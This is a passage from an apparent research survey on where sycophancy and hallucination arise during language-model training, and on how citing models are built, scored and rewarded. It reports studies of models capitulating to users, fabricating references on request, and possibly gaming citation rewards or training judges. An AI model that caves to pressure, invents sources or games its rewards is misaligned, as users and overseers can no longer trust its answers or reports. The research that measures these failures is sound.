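Yang and colleagues also looked for training data that might teach sycophancy. Inside a model, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. They averaged the difference between these lists for agreeing and disagreeing answers to get a sycophancy "direction". Adding this direction to the model's activity roughly doubled the sycophancy scores of SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 on 20 test prompts, but hardly changed OLMo 3's. They then measured how strongly each training example pointed along this direction. On average, SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples in two of the model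 families and somewhat lower in OLMo 3. But SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. Many of these datasets contained personas, with named characters and cheerful wording.

This is weaker evidence than the checkpoint scores. The number of examples doesn't measure their influence, particularly since preference methods train on the difference between two responses, and in all three families the preferred responses pointed further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. Other chatbots that had been through preference alignment wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, so human preferences could have shaped the SFT examples too. Yang and colleagues had no way to trace that influence.

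### Deference starts early and capitulation later

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated prompt deference from capitulation and found that the two begin at different training stages. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the probability each model gave to each option instead of grading free text.

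They needed a finer measure than the rate of changed answers, because a model can keep its answer either because the user hardly influenced it or because it started out very sure. Their measure of firmness is the gap between the model's own answer and the one the user suggests:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which a suggestion shrinks this gap:

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion.

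A flip occurs when the suggested option becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a question offers only 1932 and 1934 as opening years for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. One model gives 1932 a probability of 75%, a gap of 1.1, and another gives it 99%, a gap of 4.6. The user then says "I think the answer is 1934", which is a push of 2 for both models. The first model now gives 1934 a probability of 71%, so its answer changes. The second still gives 1932 a probability of 93%. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more resistant, although the user influenced both equally.

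Post-training made this difference important. It increased the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when the prompt contained a wrong answer, but they were no less open to influence.

To study that influence, Yao and colleagues varied who made the claim. For example, a professor's statement moved the base models more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They made ten such comparisons for each lineage and dataset. In 196 of the 200 cases, the released model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model. They conclude that prompt deference comes from pretraining.

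That conclusion applies better to the ranking of sources than to the strength of their influence. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of mentioning an option, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, a claim from the user or a professor added two to four units. In the Llama lineage, the added effect stayed close to that of the base model.

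Capitulation showed a different pattern. After the model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its answer. The base models dropped at most 20% of their answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the firmest. The comparison excludes the OLMo 2 base model, which stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The released models dropped more than half of their answers in the least firm fifth and between 6% and 52% in the firmest.

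Naming a wrong answer had a larger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, the models that had been through SFT or later stages adopted the wrong option on 12 to 52% of questions they could otherwise answer. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they adopted it on 61 to 100%. Most of these models no longer kept their firm answers much more often than their doubtful ones, and OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighed the claim as evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a doubtful one. The released version of Qwen2.5 did keep firm answers more often, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest.

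Models seldom changed firm answers in response to claims in the prompt, which fits the theoretical prediction that confident models hardly shift. Capitulation after a user objects fits the prediction less well. A model can be almost certain of 1932 when it reads the question and still be likely to say "You're right, it was 1934" once the user has objected. In that case, the model's confidence in the fact is separate from its tendency to concede, and more knowledge about the bridge would improve only its confidence.

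### Where the two checkpoint studies disagree

Base models were the most sycophantic on SycEval, but Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers. Both groups tested the Llama 3.1 base model, which is the starting point for Tülu 3. It dropped 59% of its correct answers on SycEval and at most 20% in the study by Yao and colleagues.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the user said. SycEval's rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to appeals to authority, justifications and citations, while the 20% figure is for an objection that gave no reason or alternative. When the objection named another option, the Llama base model switched to it about half the time, which is much closer to 59%. The form of the answers also matters, because base models often produce malformed replies in open conversation. Yang and colleagues filtered out the ones they could recognise,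 but a second model still had to judge the rest.

The two studies agree about the stages after SFT. In both, preference alignment made Tülu 3 less likely to drop a right answer, while capitulation rose at each of these stages in an OLMo model (OLMo 3 in one study, OLMo 2 in the other). Preference alignment can therefore raise or lower capitulation, which is consistent with the covariance theorem.

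Yao and colleagues cite two studies that remain hard to fit with the other findings. In one, base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers under a bare challenge. In the other, capitulation grew mainly during preference alignment. Yao and colleagues' own test uses only a single-letter answer, which the model gives without any reasoning. Their results for push and firmness held in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but developers of the leading commercial models don't release the checkpoints needed for such a study.

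### Preference data, grading rules and user profiles

Preference alignment may still contribute to sycophancy through its data, even if it isn't the main source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF again, the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, along with two others: votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. A grading model classified each user's claim as valid or invalid, then rated how much each response agreed with it. The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

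| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People tended to prefer responses that agreed with the user, but often when the user was right. The early evidence came from HH-RLHF, which had the largest overall margin of the three datasets, so it may have made the preference look more general than it is. Chatbot Arena voters, however, strongly favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims. Training on even warranted agreement could teach a model to agree in general, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

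The researchers trained models on the judgments of another AI. The judging model scores responses against a written rubric, so the developer's wording replaces people's preferences. From 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that suppressed it. Its instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but some of the rubrics still rewarded agreement. The one for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

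After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases under the emphasising rubrics and 36.93% under the suppressing ones. The 2.95-point difference is small but consistent: it had the same sign for all 20 values and grew throughout training. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice.

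Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which training models to be warm both reduced their accuracy and increased their sycophancy. Warmth, like social harmony, is a goal that doesn't explicitly include agreement. The lower accuracy alone doesn't establish that the models invented more.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced their largest measured effect without any training, by putting a paragraph describing the user before each of 3,298 test messages, as a chatbot with a memory might. They compared the answers of 14 models with and without this profile. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and when a long technical conversation separated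 the profile from the question, the total rise was only 2.42 points. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often real users meet the problem. Still, the same trained model could correct one person more than another.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Theoretical work traces hallucination to pretraining, but SFT can add to it. If an example answer contains facts that are new to the base model, training on it may teach the model to state things it hasn't learned. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this on Qwen 3 4B in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). They split each example answer into separate claims and asked the base model five questions about each claim. They counted a claim as known if the model gave a matching answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two.

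They then built three training sets from the same prompts, in which known claims made up 100%, 50% or 0% of the claims that depended on factual knowledge. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. After training, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims declined 214 times, compared with 13 times for the 50% model and 4 times for the 0% model. When it answered, its source supported 51.8% of its claims, compared with 39.5% and 39.1% for the other two models.

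The three sets contained equally many refusals and differed in how much of their other material the model already knew, so the model didn't learn to decline just by seeing more refusals. The more cautious model also stated fewer supported facts in total, 2,679 against 4,268 for the 50% version. Going from 50% known claims to none made almost no difference, so a moderate amount of unfamiliar material caused most of the harm in this experiment. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity: when every fact of a certain type was new to a model, even a small amount of such data markedly increased hallucination.

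Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that new facts also cause errors by making a model lose knowledge it already had. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, and tested it on other questions that it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these first reached 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

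To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If SFT harmed the model by teaching it to guess, both kinds should have done similar damage. With a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. They conclude that new facts overwrite old ones when the model represents their subjects in similar ways.

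This doesn't rule out learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had once known, whereas the biographies included people it may never have known anything about. Learned guessing can explain why a model writes confident biographies of people it knows nothing about, even if overwriting can explain why it loses facts it once knew. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or further pretraining for adding facts, since SFT uses too few examples to teach them reliably.

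### One model measured for both failures

Becker and colleagues also tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the model in which sycophancy rose most consistently after SFT. When asked for the same 500 biographies, it declined 9 after SFT, 200 after preference alignment and 229 after RLVR. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then to 51.8%. Over the same stages, its tendency to drop a right answer rose from 60.5% to 67.9%, and its agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 93.5%.

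This is the most direct evidence so far that hallucination and sycophancy respond to different signals. Training taught OLMo 3 to decline a question about an unfamiliar person, but not to resist pressure from a user. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and the improvement was uneven. On a broader benchmark, where about half the subjects have no Wikipedia page, refusals rose only from 7 to 29 out of 500, and the supported share of claims hardly changed.

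### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

RLVR had the opposite effect on abstention in earlier work. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering were worse at recognising unanswerable questions than comparable models without this training. This was also true in mathematics, which the training had covered. Allowing one model to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

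The two results don't contradict each other, because the kinds of question, the models and the training recipes all differed. Declining to describe an unknown person requires recognizing that a name is unfamiliar. If a question asks how long it takes to cross a footbridge at 5 kilometres per hour but doesn't give the length, the model has to detect the missing number. Training on problems that always have a solution doesn't reward checking for missing information.

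In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more on unanswerable tasks than on answerable ones, while people spent about the same effort on both. The researchers then rewarded 4- and 8-billion-parameter models for efficiently working out whether a task contained all the information it needed. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that also gave credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions and naming what was missing. The model became competitive with the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on those questions and still did well on answerable ones. Guessing therefore results from which responses are rewarded, rather than from reinforcement learning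 itself.

Models may not need long reasoning to spot an unanswerable question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models often show signs in their reasoning that they have recognised a question as unanswerable, then answer it anyway. This seems more like sycophancy than ignorance, because the model goes along with a request it has some reason to refuse.

### One set of neurons for both failures

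Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose in *H-Neurons* that hallucination and sycophancy share a cause, which they call over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If they are right, the training signals may differ even though the mechanism inside the network is the same.

A language model contains many thousands or millions of neurons, units that each compute a single number. Gao and colleagues asked six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the key words of its answer. They then fitted a classifier to predict errors from as few neurons as possible, and called the neurons whose activity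 indicated an error H-Neurons. These made up less than 0.1% of all neurons. In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of trivia answers as right or wrong, compared with 65.2% for a classifier built on the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and, in most models, on questions about things that don't exist.

Next they multiplied the H-Neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Raising the activity generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. Lowering it generally had the opposite effect. In Gemma 3 4B, however, sycophancy first rose and then fell as the factor increased.

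The classifiers still predicted errors when Gao and colleagues applied them to the base models, so the H-Neurons seem to form during pretraining. This is compatible with the finding that capitulation arises later, because Gao and colleagues tested only whether the neurons predicted hallucination in the base models, not whether they caused capitulation. A base model could contain neurons linked to unsupported answers, and later training could connect those neurons to capitulation.

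In one test, they count a model as over-compliant if it follows a misleading passage in the prompt, but a system that cites retrieved documents needs its model to follow those documents. If the same neurons help a model use accurate documents, turning them down could make it ignore its sources as well as its user.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim in two 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. They could again predict errors from a few neurons, very well on biomedical questions but only modestly on open web questions. But the selected neurons were not special, since 19 of the 22 found in Gemma 3 across three datasets were highly correlated with neurons the method had not selected. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced sets of neurons that overlapped only moderately, and no neuron appeared in the sets for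 all three datasets. When several neurons carry the same signal, a method that looks for the smallest set picks among them more or less arbitrarily.

Turning the neurons off also had a much smaller effect than the original work suggests. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons in the same layers were turned off. A drop is surprising for neurons that supposedly promote hallucination. This may be partly because Cavus and colleagues' judge marks refusals as incorrect, so a model that abstained more would lose points. They didn't test sycophancy. Their results undermine the idea of a small, unique set of neurons that developers could switch off, but leave open whether hallucination and capitulation share a more widely distributed mechanism.

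### Sycophancy about facts and about opinions

In some models, sycophancy has no single internal representation, which makes a shared mechanism less plausible. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two kinds of capitulation. In the factual kind, a model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In the opinion kind, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's view.

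Baez and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect one kind of sycophancy (factual or opinion) from the model's internal activity, then tested it on the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 3 12B, the probe for factual sycophancy scored 0.98 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.61. Interventions also showed more overlap between the two kinds in Gemma than in Llama. The researchers computed a direction for each kind and added it to the model's activity. In Gemma, the directions were nearly parallel, and each changed both kinds of behaviour about equally. In Llama, they were almost at right angles, and each worked much better on its own kind.

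Without spoiling Llama's responses, Baez and colleagues could reduce its opinion sycophancy only to 14% with a single combined direction, but to 7% with two separate directions. Separating the directions lowered factual sycophancy only from 11% to 9%. A defence that supplies facts might therefore correct a Llama model's false agreement about a date but not its agreement about politics, while in Gemma the two might change together.

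Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead of subject. They gave Gemma 2 personas that agreed out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, and put each through 948 situations with social pressure. A classifier could identify the persona perfectly from the model's internal activity, but only 57.8% of the time from its text. Because each persona came from different instructions, which the model also has to represent, the classifier may have detected the instructions instead of the motives. When they removed the instructions and used only different situations, the classifier still reached 96.7%, though it could have relied on differences between the situations. All three modes shared one dominant direction in the model's internal activity, and the differences between them were comparatively small.

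## Experiments with models that cite sources

Since 2021, researchers have trained models to cite sources so that people can check the answers, and have tested how trustworthy the citations are. The results depend heavily on where a citation comes from. A model can recall it from training or choose it from documents it has just read, or a search program can find it after the answer is complete.

### Three designs

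In the first design, a closed-book model writes both the answer and its references from memory. It generates a reference one likely token at a time, like any other text, producing a surname common in the field, a title that fits the topic, and a plausible journal and year. It never checks a catalogue. This design guarantees none of the four properties of a good citation: existence, support, faithfulness and an accurate source. Even if the model recalls a real and relevant book, it may have learned the fact from somewhere else.

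In the second design, the system retrieves passages before the model answers. It numbers the best ones, the model puts a passage number after each sentence it writes, and a program turns the numbers into links. If the program accepts only numbers on the list, every citation leads to a real document. For example, a model given five passages about the Sydney Harbour Bridge can't cite a nonexistent memoir by the chief engineer. It can still cite passage 5 for a sentence that only passage 2 supports. Retrieving first makes faithful citations possible, because the model can base its answer on the passages, but it can also answer from memory and add a number that looks right.

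Some systems restrict the model further. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a passage from a paper and searches for the work that the passage cites. The model's answer must be a paper that it has already retrieved and that has a record in Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. Other systems allow only exact quotations. This guarantees that the quoted words appear in the source, though not that they support the answer.

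In the third design, the model writes its whole answer first. A program then splits the answer into claims, searches for each one and attaches the best match. The sources exist because they come from a search index, and a verifier, to the extent that it is reliable, can discard any that don't support their sentence. But the citations can't be faithful, since the model finished writing before the search began. Wallat and colleagues come to the same conclusion about a mixed version, in which the model reads documents before answering but a second, independent search supplies the citations. The search also favours sources that agree with what the model wrote. If the model wrongly writes that a bridge opened in 1934, the search may well return a blog with the same error.

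None of the three designs secures the fourth property, the accuracy of the source itself.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually measure support with an entailment check, in which a classifier predicts whether the cited passage implies the sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence.

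Suppose a model has received passages A, B and C and writes this answer:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Passages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The two halves of the arch met in August 1930. | A | A |
| Workers completed the deck in June 1931. | A, B | A |
| The bridge opened to the public in 1934. | A, C | none |
| John Bradfield was the chief engineer. | none | none |

Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50%. Two of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 40%. The false sentence about 1934 lowers recall as much as the true but uncited sentence about Bradfield.

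Removing the three useless citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. Removing the last two sentences as well would bring both scores to 100%, so a model can also improve its scores by writing less. A sentence may also combine a date from one passage with a name from another. Neither passage alone implies the sentence, so some versions of the check join all the cited passages before comparing them with the sentence.

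### From WebGPT to automatic scoring

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and scroll. It could quote only text that appeared on the current page, and the system saved each quote with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotes and used them to write an answer.

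The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations and trained a reward model on the comparisons. Their best system used the 175-billion-parameter model to write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred these answers to the demonstrators' answers. In 69%, they preferred them to the top-voted answers from the Reddit forum that had supplied the questions, even though the researchers had removed the citations for that comparison.

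Citations mattered more during training. Nakano and colleagues showed judges the extracts beside each answer so that they could assess its accuracy without researching every question themselves. But the model chose the extracts, and a one-sided selection could persuade a judge as easily as a fair one.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) made the evidence easier to check. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, wrote a claim, then a document title, then a quotation. As it wrote the quotation, the system allowed only text that exactly matched the document. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and chose the better of two answers. The researchers fine-tuned the model on answers that passed both tests, trained a reward model on the raters' judgments, then used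 reinforcement learning to raise the reward.

GopherCite sent each question to Google, wrote several answers from different results and returned the one with the highest reward. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. The system could also decline to answer when the reward fell below a chosen threshold. When it declined a little under a third of the questions, the rates on the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

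In making these gains, the system also withheld many good answers. If it declined exactly a third of the factual questions, about 60% of the answers it withheld were good (0.80 = ⅔ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.60). The same calculation gives about 40% for explanations. The reward model tended to score good answers higher than bad ones, but it was far from separating them reliably.

Later work replaced many of the human raters with classifiers. In the 2023 ALCE benchmark, as Khan and Bhuyan describe it, models must cite supplied passages sentence by sentence, and most evaluations of this kind now score whether each passage supports its sentence. The models have also become much smaller, and recent open systems have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The largest change is that researchers now use citation scores as rewards in training as well as to evaluate models.

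### Demanding references from memory

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested the closed-book design. They gave four models 144 questions from six broad academic fields and asked for a paragraph with a reference list in response to each. The first prompt asked for five references with no further conditions. The second restricted publication dates, usually to about the last five years, the third asked for a literature survey with eight references, and the fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents. The fifth combined these three conditions. The table gives the percentage of references that the researchers could match to a real publication.

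| Model | Plain | Recent dates | Survey | No claim of access | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Under the date restriction, at most 2.7% of references in any condition had years outside the requested window, but hardly any of the papers were real. A developer who checked only the format and dates would have seen nearly perfect compliance. The survey prompt helped Claude Sonnet and hurt Qwen, perhaps because the larger model had memorized enough well-known papers to fill a longer list.

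The percentages are somewhat too low, because the matching was strict. Zhao and colleagues compared each reference with database records and gave the title 60% of the weight, the authors 20%, the year 15% and the venue 5%. A score of 0.85 or more counted as a match, and a score below 0.60 as a fabrication. A reference with a perfect title and year but the wrong authors and venue would score 0.75 and count as unresolved. Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and they could not settle the other 15. None of the four models is current, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the rates.

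Every prompt in that experiment asked for references, so it can't show the effect of asking for them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no suitable source. Each checkpoint answered under four conditions: no further instruction, a request for at least two citations, a request for a long answer, and a note that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing.

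In models that had gone through SFT or later training stages, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the effect. The base models in this group invented fewer references when asked for citations, but mainly because they seldom cited anything. In Qwen2.5 72B, a fourth base model that Naboulsi added later, the share rose from 48% to 72%.

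An answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one. Across all 12 checkpoints, the request raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. Adjusting for this number made the effect considerably smaller but did not remove it. The measured effect also depends on how carefully the researcher checks the references. The increase was from 32% to 57% before Naboulsi re-examined some references that an automatic check had wrongly accepted as real.

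The models gave these users what they asked for at the expense of truth, which resembles the over-compliance that Gao and colleagues described. This wasn't sycophancy, because the users never stated a false belief. Most of the increase in invented references came with SFT, as did the big jumps in sycophantic advice. Naboulsi says training may have rewarded answers for looking well sourced, but concludes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results equally well.

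The instruction that allowed uncertainty reduced the share of answers containing any citation from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32%. A developer without a retrieval system can therefore reduce the number of references by telling the model it may omit them, but the remaining ones may still be fabricated.

### Paying a model for real references

Whether a reference exists is easy for a program to check, which makes existence a natural training reward. In a Stanford course project, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to recall real papers without retrieval. The reward for an answer with N references was

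R = (valid − 2 × invalid) / N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation),

where "valid" and "invalid" are the numbers of references that a database search could and couldn't confirm. An answer with no references received −1.

On 40 medical questions not used in training, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps. The number of real references rose by 71%, while the total number of references per answer barely changed. Further training made the results slightly worse.

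The penalty for citing nothing was meant to stop the model from avoiding references, but it was too small. If every sentence has a citation and a share v of the references is valid, the reward is v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2. This is below −1, the penalty for citing nothing, whenever v is less than a third. Only 14.5% of the model's references were valid before training and 23.3% afterwards, with average rewards of −1.56 and −1.31, so it would have earned more by citing nothing. The model didn't learn this strategy during training, but it could have in a longer or more exploratory run.

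Goyal looked for signs of such gaming and found that answers with a positive reward cited an average of 2.5 references before training and 7.5 after it. These averages come from only three of 160 answers before training (1.9%) and four of 160 after it (2.5%), so they are weak evidence that the model moved from avoiding citations to citing honestly. A clearer problem is that the reward ignored relevance. On one specialised question, the trained model cited famous papers on other topics and received full credit because the papers were real.

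### Rewards for support

*DR Tulu* (2025) used a reward that also covers support. It describes an open 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a report with citations. The citation part of its reward is

R = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V,

where V is the share of cited passage labels that match passages the model actually retrieved. To calculate F, a judging model gives every claim one score for support (1 for full, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none) and another for whether the cited passages are relevant. The two scores combine into their harmonic mean, 2rp/(r + p), and F is the average over all claims. An uncited claim scores 1 if the judge thinks it needs no citation and 0 if it does.

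In the four-sentence answer about the bridge, the first two sentences score 1 and the last two score 0, so F is 0.5. Passages A, B and C are all real, so V is 1 and the reward is 0.7, even though the opening date is false. This reward can encourage padding. If the model added six harmless sentences that needed no citation, and the program counted them as claims, F would rise to 0.8 and the reward to 0.88. The reward can also encourage caution, because dropping the false date and the uncited sentence instead would earn the full 1.0.

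On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised the model's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. The citation reward may not have caused much of this improvement, because the training also rewarded answers for meeting criteria specific to each question and used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of the main run. In a separate test, the researchers continued training from step 650 both with and without the citation reward. After another 650 steps, the overall benchmark score was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. The test doesn't rule out a benefit from the first 650 steps, and its results don't separate citation quality from the rest of the score.

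The judge is another weak point. In the same project, a model that had skipped SFT earned the highest reward during training but did much worse on the final benchmarks, which used different judges. *DR Tulu* lists exploitation of the training judge as one possible reason. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights. Its judge may rate a statement as fully supported when the source backs "most information in the statement", so a sentence with several correct details and one wrong date could pass.

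*FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for correcting its citations. The model writes an answer, labels the errors in its citations and writes a second version. It receives separate rewards for identifying the errors, the quality of both versions and the improvement between them. The reward for the first version matters because rewarding improvement alone could teach a model to start with a poor answer. *ATTRICITE* uses a simpler reward that depends only on the model's final choice of paper. The only choice counted as correct is the paper that the original author cited, so a model may get no reward for finding a different one that supports the passage equally well.

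A reward that never checks the sources may have the opposite of its intended effect. Naboulsi built a simple preference model that considered only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the finished OLMo 2 model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs, largely because they contained more citations. This doesn't show that any developer's reward model works that way, but it does show that an evaluator can easily mistake a larger number of citations for better quality.

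### Testing whether the model used its source

Precision and recall don't show whether a model relied on a passage to write its answer or found the passage afterwards. To study this, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere designed to cite retrieved documents, answer real search questions from five passages. They took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to another passage and asked again. The phrase was usually only a few words, such as "Emperor penguin", and added no information about the question. A model that cited a passage for its content should not switch its citation to the altered passage.

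Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The prompt had the model write a version without citations before the version with them, which may have encouraged it to match sources to finished sentences.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and added a control without planted words. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer. If any later citation of such a passage counts as a failure, the failure rate is 79–90% with the planted words and 100% without them. The control rate is 100% because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. Counting only citations for the original claim reduced the rate to 11–20%.

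When the researchers planted words in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the model switched its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions. The rate was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on questions about other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger to show that he played the Joker in a Batman film. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the original article was still available.

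These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+, but the model, the prompt, the planted words and the method of counting all differed. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words really were in the passage, so a model could have cited it to follow the instruction to use only the passages. A citation that doesn't change isn't necessarily faithful either. A model might answer from memory and then choose the passage that best supports the answer, and planting a few words elsewhere wouldn't reveal this. The test therefore measures how easily matching words can change a model's citations, which is only one part of faithfulness.

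The same experiment included three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5 7B with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. One, R-Search, did 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words during training and penalising the model when its citation follows them, but they haven't tried it.

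van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside the model instead. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a sentence that contained the answer or an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved between opening a citation and ending the sentence. Many parts of the network contributed. An important early signal marked that the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word itself was not among the strongest influences.

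This fits the planting results, since both suggest that models cite partly by matching words or names. But the irrelevant sentences were about different subjects, so a matching name made the two conditions easy to tell apart. A harder test would use a sentence that mentions Uganda without giving its capital. Van Dort and Heuss did show that the parts they found affect behaviour. Increasing their activity by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and reducing the activity of a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On harder questions that required several documents, the increase raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

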